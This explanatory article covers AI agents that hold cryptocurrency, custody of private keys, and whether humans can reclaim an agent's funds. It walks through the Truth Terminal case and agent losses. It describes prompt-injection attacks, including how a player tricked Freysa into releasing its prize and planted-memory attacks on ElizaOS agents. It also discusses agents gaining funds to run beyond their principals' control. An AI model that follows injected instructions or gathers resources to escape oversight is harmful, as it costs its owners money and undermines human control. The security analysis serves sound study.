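# AI agents that hold cryptocurrency, and whether anyone can take it back

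## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold cryptocurrency?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Cryptocurrency is money, or something people trade like money, that exists as entries in a blockchain, a public record of which many independent computers keep identical copies. Some agents now use cryptocurrency to trade, pay for services and receive funds from strangers. People often say that such an agent "has" a certain sum, which can mean anything from being able to ask a company to pay a bill to running on the same system as the only copy of the secret key that controls the funds. Whether a human can take the money back depends largely on the arrangement.

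### Keys, addresses and payments

Control of an ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, depends on two numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key is random and secret. Software computes the public key from it, and then uses the public key to compute the address to which others send funds. Nobody can work back from the address to the private key, so the address can be public. To pay, the holder uses the private key to produce a signature, a number that is valid only for that payment and that every computer on the network can check. The coins never leave the ledger. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation, states that "you never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". Whoever can sign for an address can spend its funds, because the check does not depend on who or what produced the signature.

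A signed order of this kind is called a transaction. It specifies a recipient, an amount and the most the sender will pay in fees, and it includes a serial number so that nobody can run the same order twice. Part of the fee goes to a validator, an operator who gathers transactions into blocks and adds them to the record. *Transactions*, from the same documentation, gives the example of a simple transfer that takes 21,000 units of computation. At 200 gwei a unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), the fee is 0.0042 ether, so someone who sends 1 ether spends 1.0042 in total. The network destroys 0.00399 ether of the fee and the validator keeps 0.00021. Whoever controls an address that holds other assets but no ether cannot move those assets unless somebody else covers the fee.

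Confirmation makes a payment hard to undo. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and the glossary *Some Bitcoin words you might hear* recommends waiting for six or more confirmations before relying on a large payment. On Ethereum, a block is eventually "finalized", after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it.

Blockchains also carry tokens, which are assets that people create on top of an existing chain. A memecoin is a token with no claim on income or assets, whose price depends on attention. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Companies issue most stablecoins. In AI, "token" also means a unit of text that a model reads or writes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that an agent may use up both kinds in one task.

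Tokens are usually held in smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold assets and release them only under their coded rules. A contract has an address but no private key, and on Ethereum it runs only when a transaction triggers it.

People keep their keys in a wallet, a program or device that stores keys rather than coins. In self-custody, only the holder has the private key. Otherwise, an exchange or another company controls the key and pays out on the customer's instruction. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the risk of each arrangement: a self-custodian who loses the key permanently loses the assets, and a company's customer may lose access if the company is hacked or goes bankrupt.

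### The parts of an agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the control program around the model. The model takes in and returns text. According to *Phronix* (2026), it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the control program puts back into its prompt. Memory is therefore a set of files or a database that the control program reads and updates. Tools are functions, such as searching the web, running a command or sending a payment, that the control program can run when the model's output includes a request for them. The model has no other way to act on the world. As *SkVM* (2026) explains, the control program manages the connection to the model and passes on every tool call; Claude Code and OpenClaw are two widely used examples. An agent also needs a host, somebody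 who runs the machine or cloud account it operates on.

These parts seldom belong to one party. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The index covers general-purpose products and leaves out small specialised ones, so it is only indirect evidence about agents built for cryptocurrency. But set-up guides for those agents also combine parts from different companies. In the guide for Base, a blockchain launched by the exchange company Coinbase, developers put two credentials into one settings file, one for Coinbase's wallet service and one for a model from OpenAI or a compatible supplier. The developer or user usually runs the control program and its memory on a laptop or a rented cloud server. At the top of this chain is the principal, the person or organization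 the agent acts for.

### One payment from request to confirmation

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice for 1 ether.

1. The control program puts the instruction, the invoice, some notes from memory and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The user can leave the payment tool off the list. The model company can refuse the request or close the account, and anyone who has tampered with the invoice or the notes can change the recipient.
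2. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. In AgentKit, a toolkit that Coinbase's *Architecture Explained* describes, this could be an action called "transfer", with required inputs and a piece of code that does the work. The model may decline, or get the amount wrong. Because it samples its answers, the same prompt can lead to a payment on one run and a refusal on the next.
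3. The control program compares the request with the permissions its developer has set, and runs the tool or does not. The developer can put a human here. With *request-wallet-sign*, a utility listed on Ethereum's website, the agent sends the details to a browser page, and a person reads a plain-English summary and approves the signature.
4. A signer builds the transaction and signs it. If a wallet company does the signing, it can refuse: Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* come with caps per session and per transaction, and the company behind Circle's *Agent Wallets* screens every transfer against sanctions rules. If the key lies in a file on the developer's own machine, no outside company makes this check.
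5. One of the network's computers broadcasts the transaction to a pool of pending ones. Its operator could decline, though any other node would serve. Nobody can now alter the recipient or the amount, since the signature would no longer fit. The pool is public, however, and Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, warns that traders profit by slipping their own orders in ahead of a visible one. That can worsen the price when an agent swaps one token for another; it does not change a plain transfer.
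6. A validator picks the transaction for a block. One validator may pass it over and a later one accept it, and a low fee can leave it waiting. In the meantime anyone else with the same private key can sign a competing transaction with the same serial number and a higher fee.
7. The block becomes final. The recipient now has the ether, although an exchange may still refuse to turn it into dollars.

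Most chances to refuse a payment come before it is signed, and they belong to the people and companies around the agent. After signing, a single party can delay a payment in ether but will find it hard to prevent. Stablecoins are an exception because the issuing company can usually freeze them at a given address.

### Where the key is

The model never needs the private key during this sequence. It did not learn the key in training, and a model that keeps nothing between calls has nowhere of its own to store one. The key can be in a file that the control program reads, or with a signing service that the program contacts. In a third arrangement, a smart contract holds the assets and accepts instructions from the agent's address, within rules that someone wrote beforehand.

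A model comes closest to having the key itself when the key is put in its prompt or the model generates it, but this is also one of the worst ways to keep anyone else from using the key. Base's *Wallet setup* advises against it because the key becomes part of the conversation text, where intermediate software can log or leak it and any system with access to the prompt history could extract it. The model company's servers would also process it.

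Commercial services instead keep the private key away from the agent's program and give it an API key, a password for the company's service. Cobo's *Technical architecture* specifies that the program can use the API key to submit requests and that the model "never sees, holds, or derives private keys". OpenSea's *Set up an onchain agent* describes the managed wallets it supports similarly. Both are vendors' accounts of their own products, not independent audits. Alqithami calls a private key a "bearer asset", which, like a banknote, works for whoever has it. An agent with only an API key has a permission that the company can cancel.

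An agent "holds" a private key when a program on somebody's machine can use the key to produce a valid signature. The machine's administrator can usually read the key too, unless it is stored in trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner.

### Four conditions of possession

From here on, a holder possesses an asset only if it can spend the asset, stop others from spending it, resist attempts to freeze it, and keep acting without the principal's support. In everyday life, someone with one of these abilities usually has the others, so one word is usually enough. But someone who handles money for another person has only some of them. For example, an employer might entrust 1,000 dollars to an employee or to an AI agent.

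| Arrangement | Can spend | Can exclude others | Can withstand freezing | Can go on without the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes in the employee's pocket | Yes | Yes, while she guards them | Yes | Yes |
| Card on the employer's bank account | Yes, up to a limit | No | No | No |
| Ether under a key that only the employee has | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ether under a key in a file on the employer's server, for an agent to use | Yes, while the server runs | No | Yes | No |

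A small change in the arrangement alters only one entry. If the employer pays the money into the employee's own bank account, she can shut him out and keep spending after he dismisses her, but the bank can still freeze the account. Similarly, if she holds stablecoins in self-custody, the issuer can freeze them. If the employer has kept a copy of her recovery phrase, the list of words from which software can rebuild a wallet, she can no longer exclude him, but her position is otherwise unchanged.

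Exclusion is also the hardest condition for an outsider to verify. A signature proves that someone with the key signed, but the blockchain doesn't record how many copies of the key exist. Brokers in the United States ran into this problem because rules require them to have "possession or control" of customers' assets. King & Spalding's *SEC Clarifies Broker Dealer Custody Rules for Crypto Assets* explains that a broker whose key has been duplicated for any reason cannot be sure that its control is exclusive. Any claim that an AI, and no human, controls an address is open to the same doubt.

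An agent differs most from a person in the last column. The employee who leaves with her key can sign from any computer, but an agent needs a running machine and access to a model, and its principal usually pays for both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim, made by companies advertising wallets, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It argues that a wallet automates payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each one, but doesn't make the agent harder to shut down, because operators can still turn off the model or the servers.

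*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) may seem to contradict the paper discussed above, which Juels also worked on, but the two are compatible because they address different conditions. The 2025 paper concludes that there may be no practical way to stop a harmful agent's transactions, since banks can halt payments and freeze accounts but generally nobody can do so on a blockchain. The inability to freeze funds does not by itself take away the developer's copy of the key or ability to shut the agent down. The paper's more alarming case also assumes that the agent works under a pseudonym or runs on a decentralized network with no single host to turn it off.

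### Stopping an agent and reclaiming its assets

Turning off the server stops the agent but does not move any money. To reclaim assets, meaning to bring them back under a human's control, somebody needs a valid signature, a contract rule that allows a withdrawal, or an issuer or custodian willing to act. People often treat stopping an agent and reclaiming its assets as the same power. With a company-run wallet they nearly are, since the user who cuts off the agent's access can normally withdraw the balance too.

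In other cases, the power to stop the agent is separate from the power to take its assets. If the only copy of a private key was on a server and the host wipes it, the agent stops and nobody can move the assets, though they remain visible on the blockchain. A developer with a spare copy of the key can empty the address while the agent keeps running, and the agent may then receive new funds. Neither power can recover a payment that has already become final, unless the recipient's holdings can be frozen or seized.

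The distinction matters because arguments about AI power often count money as a resource that an AI system might gather for its own ends. Marino and Juels call the ability to acquire cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources", which safety researchers already class as dangerous. They also note that some tests of whether a model could copy itself include setting up a Bitcoin wallet, but doing so meets at most the first condition. A large balance that a developer can withdraw adds to the developer's power, and the agent can use it only as long as the developer agrees. Lending an agent money still carries risk, since the agent can spend all of it before anyone objects. But humans can withdraw whatever remains, which they could not do if the agent possessed the money. An agent that met the first three conditions could also use its funds to pay for a new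 host, which is part of what it needs to meet the fourth.

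## Who controls the tokens given to Truth Terminal?

Truth Terminal is an account on X (formerly Twitter) that posts text written by a language model. In October 2024 several outlets called it the first AI millionaire because strangers had sent cryptocurrency to a wallet that carried its name. The model could not spend any of it. Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand-based researcher who built the account, managed the wallet, and in January 2025 he announced a foundation to take it over. The model did affect what the tokens were worth. The usual figure for their value, about $40 million, is a poor guide to what anyone could have bought with them.

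### The model and its first grant

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model to talk to each other indefinitely, and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Some of them produced a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that has circulated online since the late 1990s. Ayrey wrote a paper on this religion with Claude's help. He then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, by training it further on text he chose. A chronology of the case, *Truth Terminal*, describes this text as the paper plus about 500 of the strangest conversations from the website, while Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, describes it as Ayrey's own exchanges with Claude.

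The account began posting on 17 June 2024. The model wrote to a simulated command line, and when it produced the command "twitter post" followed by some text, a program published the text on X. Ayrey later said that the model wrote all of its posts and that he had put no information into its prompts. But he did choose among its outputs. Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racist material and decided which messages the account would answer. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey said "I select branches on this", meaning that he picked which of the model's possible continuations of a text to pursue.

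Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, noticed the account that summer and asked what it would do with some money. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the model asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security. It also mentioned a plan to launch a crypto token. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, with "no strings attached" according to the Vietnamese news site Index.vn. Although the model negotiated the grant, the chronology records that the bitcoin went to Ayrey's wallet.

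### GOAT and the gifts that followed

On the evening of 10 October 2024, the account posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user drew its attention to a new memecoin of the same name, GOAT for short. About two hours after that, Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin, and it said yes within twelve minutes. This sequence comes from the chronology, whereas The Information reports that the bot promoted GOAT at once and without prompting from Ayrey. The chronology is the better guide because it gives a time for each post, though it also shows that a stranger raised the subject before Ayrey did.

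Truth Terminal had written for months about launching a coin, but someone else created GOAT, using pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. Lazar writes that nobody had established who created it, and that Ayrey had signalled in August that he might do something similar, though this doesn't prove that he made GOAT. Andreessen denied creating the token or owning any of it.

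Another user then asked the account for a Solana address, and it posted one, but this doesn't show that the model could sign transactions from that address. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain-tracking company Arkham, describes the bot as "creating a wallet" but later says that humans had to help. By 15 October the address held 1.93 million GOAT, which Arkham valued at about $635,000. Five days later the price reached 52 cents and the holding passed $1 million.

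CoinGape credited the rise to "strategic investments" and to a bot that trades on its own, but its article also reports that the wallet's 20 million units of Fartcoin, another memecoin, had been a gift. The GOAT was also a gift. Anyone can send a token to any address without the recipient's key or consent. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* counted more than 300 different tokens in the wallet within two weeks of GOAT's launch, most of them without real value. It compared the wallet to a billboard, since people who checked it would see the name of whatever coin a promoter had sent. The long list of holdings was therefore better evidence of how many promoters wanted the account's attention than of the model's skill with money.

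That attention did seem to move prices. According to the chronology, a coin called Russell gained 30 per cent within hours of a brief endorsement on 21 October. This is weak evidence, since memecoins often swing that far for no clear reason. Stronger evidence comes from Lazar, who recounts that GOAT plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a human was writing the account. Buyers apparently valued GOAT partly because they believed a machine was writing the posts. The model's involvement was therefore worth money to anyone who held GOAT, including the person who held the wallet's key.

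### Who could sign

Ayrey said in a public statement that month, "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me", according to the English text preserved in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. He said that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity and leave its holdings unchanged until there was a transparent process for governing them. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* adds that he separately held 1.25 million GOAT, also given to him by other people, which he had not traded since the coin took off. Lazar put their value at more than $800,000. Ayrey therefore stood to gain from a coin that the account was promoting while he was selecting its replies. He acknowledged the problem and promised not to sell before publishing his plans for the project.

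In another post, on 21 October, Ayrey described a "strong pull" towards giving Truth Terminal the ability to transact on a blockchain, and called this the least interesting part of the project. The remark implies that the model did not yet have that ability. Blockworks likewise treated the power to sign transactions as something the model might receive later. Many people tried to trick the model into sending them its tokens, but Lazar considers these attempts pointless because the model could act only through Ayrey.

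Most of this evidence traces back to Ayrey, and the blockchain cannot confirm it. But he had little reason to falsely claim that he managed the wallet. The story of an AI with its own fortune helped the price of a coin he owned, and naming himself as the manager undercut that story. He also took on a burden, since *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the wallet.

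Ayrey said he discussed spending proposals with the model, and compared the arrangement to the "trust fund of a child star", according to Index.vn. The model's outputs reportedly included requests for $1 million to make a film about its religion and for money to "buy" Andreessen. Ayrey said he would consider requests within reasonable bounds.

Truth Terminal could not reliably get Ayrey, who held the key, to sign. He told CIP that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", and he had given it an X account and built tools for it. But he weighed its requests and could refuse them. Index.vn notes that it never got its yacht, even after the value of the wallet had passed the price of one many times over. A model that could reliably get a signature would, in practice, be able to spend without holding the key, but it would still have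 no way to stop Ayrey from using the same key for his own purposes.

Humans control Truth Terminal's wallet. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, generalizes from this case to claim that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. That goes too far, because Nous Research reports having built an agent, TEE_HEE, whose private key its developers never had.

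### The date of the $40 million

Index.vn states that the wallet held about $40 million "by April 2024", citing data from Dune Analytics, a service that compiles blockchain records. That date cannot be right, because the account first posted in June 2024, and GOAT, which Index.vn includes in the total, did not exist until October. Vasileva reported a similar figure, $43 million, in January 2025, after several weeks in which most of the wallet's tokens had risen steeply. Index.vn could conceivably have meant April 2025, but the figure belongs in January 2025 because a report from that month supports it.

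By the time the wallet was worth $43 million, it held more than 500 kinds of memecoin. One of them, BORI, accounted for over $25 million of that and had also arrived as a gift. Vasileva warns that such tokens would be hard to sell "without essentially killing the projects".

### Why paper value overstates spending power

Websites calculate a wallet's paper value by multiplying the number of tokens by the price in the latest trade, which may have involved a few hundred dollars. This assumes that buyers would take the entire holding at that price, and for a memecoin they usually would not.

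The reason is easiest to see in the pools where many memecoins trade. A pool is a smart contract that holds two assets, here a memecoin and dollars in the form of a stablecoin, and exchanges one for the other with whoever asks. In the most common design the contract follows the rule x · y = k, where x is the number of tokens in the pool, y is the number of dollars, and k is a constant. The price of a very small trade is y divided by x. Someone who sells tokens makes x larger, and the contract pays out just enough dollars for the product to remain k. If the seller adds d tokens, the dollars left in the pool are k / (x + d), and the seller receives the difference:

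payout = y − k / (x + d) = y · d / (x + d)

Take a pool with 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000. These numbers are invented and do not describe any token in Truth Terminal's wallet. The price is $1 and k is 1,000,000,000,000. A holder with 10,000,000 tokens appears to have $10 million. If she sells all of them, the pool has 11,000,000 tokens afterwards, and the rule leaves it with 1,000,000,000,000 / 11,000,000, or about $90,909. She receives the other $909,091, before fees, which is roughly 9 cents a token. The same pool treats smaller sellers much better:

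| Tokens sold | Paper value at $1 | Dollars received | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,909 | $0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0.25 |
| 10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $909,091 | $0.008 |

However many tokens she sells, she cannot take out more than the $1,000,000 that other people have put in. Splitting the sale into smaller portions does not help unless new buyers arrive between them. Selling 5,000,000 tokens brings in $833,333 and selling the next 5,000,000 brings in $75,758, the same total as selling all 10,000,000 at once. Real tokens often trade in several pools and on ordinary exchanges too, so a seller's proceeds depend on all the buyers she can reach.

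The important measure is therefore the size of a holding relative to its market, which differed greatly among the tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet. GOAT was the favourable case because the wallet held only around 0.2 per cent of the coins. Lazar gave a price of 85 cents and a total market value of almost $900 million, which imply about a billion coins, and the wallet held 1.93 million. He thought these could probably be sold for a good part of their value without shifting the price.

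A coin called SCOOP was close to the opposite extreme. Fans had found an outline for it in the conversations between the two Claudes, including a wish that its author hold half the supply. Somebody created the coin and sent half the supply to the wallet. Blockworks reports that this holding was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Its value could fall this much without any sale from the wallet. Because the wallet held half of all SCOOP, an attempt to sell would have run into the problem in the bottom row of the table.

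Traders also watched the wallet constantly, which the formula doesn't account for. They would have taken even a small sale by the account that had inspired a coin as bad news for that coin.

### The Fartcoin sale and the foundation

Ayrey and a finance committee took up this problem in early January 2025. They accepted an anonymous offer to buy Fartcoin in a private, over-the-counter deal and completed the sale on 21 January. *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (ChainCatcher, 2025) reports that the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect market prices. The standfirst of Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* quotes Ayrey as saying the tokens should be "held responsibly".

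Vasileva reports that 15 million Fartcoin were sold and about 5.1 million remained at a new address. (She writes "billion", but the stated value of $7.41 million at $1.45 each fits only millions.) Together these match the 20 million that CoinGape had reported as a gift worth $40,000 when it arrived. At the January price, the 15 million were worth nearly $22 million on paper. Neither ChainCatcher nor Vasileva gives the price the buyer paid, so the $22 million should not be treated as the proceeds. A buyer who gives up the freedom to resell would normally expect a discount.

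Some of the proceeds were used to buy more GOAT, to be held in the wallet long term. Ayrey had pledged in October to leave the holdings alone until a governance process existed, and the committee was presumably part of that process. It is debatable whether the process met his own standard of transparency, since the buyer was anonymous and the public learned of the sale only after it was complete. The sale is the clearest evidence in this case of who controls the tokens. People decided to sell and found a buyer, and the tokens were transferred without any change to the model.

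The sale and the foundation were announced together. The foundation was to manage Truth Terminal's wallet and intellectual property, and had enough capital to hire staff, make grants and buy processors. Part of the motive was tax. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. The pool arithmetic suggests that he might never have been able to raise that amount by selling them. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution. Pandey reports that his aim for 2025 was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity".

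Moving the wallet from one man to a foundation does not let the model sign transactions itself, because people run the foundation. The January reports do not identify who could sign for the foundation or how many signers had to agree. It is also unclear how far the plan for independence had progressed by late 2026.

### Influence without possession

Truth Terminal's model met none of the four conditions of possession. It could not spend the tokens, because it could not produce a signature and could only output requests. It could not exclude others from them, because Ayrey already had full use of them. Memecoins generally have no issuer that freezes them, but that protects whoever has the key. Ayrey's October pledge to leave the wallet untouched in effect froze the tokens, and the model could not undo this. Nor could the model keep operating without its principal. Its weights derived from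 a model that anyone can download, so, unlike most agents, it could not be cut off by an AI company closing an account, but it still needed someone to run it and Ayrey to choose its replies.

Ayrey, by contrast, could stop the agent, take its assets, or do both. But the price of GOAT depended on public interest in the account, so closing the account to cash out would probably have destroyed much of the tokens' value.

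This dependence is the closest the model came to having power over the money. The chronology concludes that AI systems can manipulate markets, and the account's posts appear to have raised the value of some coins. But everyone who held those coins gained from the higher prices, and the people who could sign the wallet's transactions had access to the account's own share. The model was like a celebrity whose manager controls her bank account, except that it could not dismiss those people.

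## What happened when agents could spend without human approval?

Truth Terminal's model could only generate payment requests for Ayrey. Other developers connected models to wallets and let them send payments without human approval, and three of their agents became known for losing money. A player persuaded Freysa to send about $47,000. An attacker took about $100,000 in ether from AIXBT, probably through its operators' control panel. Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 on paper because it was wrong about its own balance.

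### A prize for persuading Freysa

Freysa was a game that opened on 22 November 2024. Its developers put a language model in charge of a prize fund and instructed it to protect the money. Players paid a fee in ether for each message to the model, and the first to get it to approve a transfer would win the whole fund. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code, lists the other rules. The fund started at $3,000. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500, so the fee doubled about every 90 messages. If 1,500 attempts produced no winner, a timer would start. The fund received 70 per cent of each fee, and Bitcoinist reports that the developers took the rest.

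Some players in the Freysa challenge posed as security auditors reporting an urgent flaw, and others argued that a transfer would not break the model's rules. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported on 29 November that 195 players had made 482 attempts. The winner, p0pular.eth, convinced the model that the function for releasing the prize also accepted incoming money, then offered to donate $100, and the model called the function. A later article in The Block, *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, gives the prize as $47,316.05 and the last fee as $449.22. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* gives about $45,000 and $444.36, and the difference may only reflect the changing price of ether.

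The model failed at its task, but the money wasn't stolen, because the rules promised it to any player who succeeded. Most of it came from the players. If everything above the first $3,000 came from the 70 per cent of fees that went to the prize, players paid about $63,000 in fees and the developers kept about $19,000.

Willison describes the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection means writing text that a model will wrongly treat as an instruction. He is sceptical of such contests when the organisers hide the model's instructions, but Freysa's instructions and code were public. The stakes also gave players a reason to try hard, since by the end a message was worth its price to anyone who thought its chance of success was above about 1 in 105.

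Freysa could only give the entire fund to the player who had just written to it, or refuse. It could not buy anything for itself.

### The AIXBT control panel

AIXBT is an account on X that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and its operators present it as an autonomous agent. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55.5 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The ether came from a wallet that the account used to build model portfolios. The account called it a "simulation wallet", but it held real money.

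Marino and Juels describe the theft as a command injection attack, in which an attacker gets a computer to run commands they choose. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) raised the same possibility on the day, but only as a guess, since nobody had yet published a detailed technical explanation. But 0rxbt, who oversees the account, said that the attacker broke into a secure dashboard the team used to run the agent and queued two replies there that caused the payment. The losses were "not a result of agent manipulation", 0rxbt added.

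The AIXBT account contradicted this. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post in which the account claimed it "got baited" into sending the ether, and notes that the account also gave the loss as only 30 ether. These posts are weak evidence because the account got the amount wrong, and a language model can write a plausible story about a theft without seeing the server records that would show how it happened.

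The operator was in a better position to know, but was not neutral. The project's token fell by more than 21 per cent that day, and traders might have sold more if they had learned that any stranger could trick the agent. Still, the operator gave a specific account and admitted an embarrassing failure in the team's own security. The team also paused the dashboard, changed servers and replaced its keys, which makes more sense after a break-in than after a post on X that tricked the agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* also describes a breach of the dashboard, but it relies on a news report of the official statement, so it is not independent confirmation.

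The two versions may overlap. The attacker could have used the dashboard to give the model instructions, which it then followed. In that case, a model better at spotting suspicious strangers might not have helped, because the instructions would have come through the channel its operators normally used.

### Planted memories

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how an outsider can redirect an agent's money. It describes attacks on agents built with ElizaOS, a free framework whose bots collectively managed more than $25 million, according to a figure cited in the paper. ElizaOS protects private keys by keeping them in a part of the software that the model cannot read. Attackers could still redirect the money because the model decided when to make a payment.

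In the first experiment, the researchers gave an agent an X account and a wallet on a test network, where the currency has no value. The agent sent 0.001 ether when a reply on X simply asked for it. The same approach worked on the main Ethereum network, with real ether. The researchers then marked text from outside as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. This defense worked against the simple request but failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, because the record of that payment made a new transfer look routine.

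That weakness led the researchers to target the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored its conversations with all users, across all services, in one database and put parts of it into later prompts. The researchers sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service, that contained a false record of earlier exchanges followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question, but the software stored the whole message. Later, a different user made an ordinary request on X for the agent to send some test ether, and the agent sent it to the researchers' address.

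Patlan and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed using simulated tasks, including transfers, trades and votes in decentralized organizations. They tested four models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks. Prompt injection through outside data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but planted memories still succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time against the most advanced model. An instruction to ask the user before any payment did little against the subtlest false memories, such as one claiming that the user had already approved the action.

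The simulation put each false memory straight into the prompt, so the 55.1 per cent is the success rate once an attacker has planted one, not the chance that an attacker starting from nothing would succeed.

Further training gave the best protection. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on 2,199 blockchain requests, additional versions of those requests with planted memories, and 3,000 ordinary requests. Attacks succeeded 85.1 per cent of the time before this training and 1.7 per cent afterwards. The model also completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks correctly while under attack, up from 44.6 per cent. But the test used only 31 single-step tasks and the same kind of attack that the model had trained on. An attacker who studied the retrained model might find another approach.

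### Lobstar Wilde's missing balance

Lobstar Wilde also lost its tokens through a memory fault, but nobody had planted anything in its memory. Its developer, Nik Pash, described the failure in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. On 20 February 2026 he gave the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency. ForkLog reports that its task was to turn this into $1 million, but Pash mentions only an instruction to be itself and have fun.

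Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet. The coin's creator also gave the wallet 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to someone who had begged for money on X, and publicly mocking them.

Then the session crashed because the conversation record contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the model provider rejected every request that included it. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally has the model save important facts to files, then replaces older messages with a summary. Neither happened this time, because the crash had a different cause and the model could no longer process the record. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit of sending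 tokens to people who begged for them, but it didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook its entire balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, instead attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that observers suspected a decimal or interface error. Pash had access to the agent's records, and his account explains why the agent sent exactly what the wallet held. He had at first suspected prompt injection but ruled it out.

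Estimates of the tokens' paper value differ, partly because the price was moving. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000 and Whale Alert at $441,788, while ForkLog's figure of about $250,000 matches a post by the agent. Whale Alert reports from blockchain data that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. It is unclear how many he sold, so the size of the discount he accepted is unknown.

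Marino and Juels also say that the transfer raised the price of SOL by 32 per cent. Whale Alert attributes that rise to LOBSTAR, which is far more plausible, since LOBSTAR was a coin only a few days old and SOL is the currency of a whole network.

The publicity from the mistake led more people to trade the coin, and their fees went to the agent's wallet. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, according to Pash, who wrote that the lost money was "returning through the attention the loss created". But the recipient had returned nothing, and an agent without an audience could not count on trading fees to replace a loss.

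### Whether anyone could get the money back

Pash could still start and stop his agent's sessions, and AIXBT's team could replace its keys, but neither had a technical way to reverse a payment already sent to someone else's address. Marino and Juels argue that no entity can undo an agent's transfer to the wrong place, though they acknowledge that Ethereum's history has been rolled back at least once. Pash could have asked the recipient to return the tokens, and AIXBT's operators could have tried to identify the thief.

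Marino and Juels worry that finality leaves humans unable to undo the harm an agent does. But an agent that had accumulated money and escaped its principal's control could not recover a payment lost to fraud or its own mistake either. It would stop running if it lost the money that paid for its host, and unlike Pash's agent, it might have no developer to restart it.

These losses also show that an agent can't exclude others from its funds just by keeping its private key secret. Secrecy stops people from signing transactions themselves, but not from getting the agent to sign for them. Freysa's winner got the funds without ever obtaining a private key, because the agent's own software made the payment.

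Exclusion is a matter of degree, and one successful fraud does not show that the victim lacked it. People who are talked out of their savings still possessed the money beforehand. But agents can be exposed in ways that most people are not. Freysa had to consider a message from anyone who paid, and ElizaOS let text from one stranger affect payments for another. Someone who finds a successful attack can also try it on every agent that runs the same software. Unlike these agents, a person can often ask a bank to reverse a mistaken transfer.

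### Would a more capable model keep its money?

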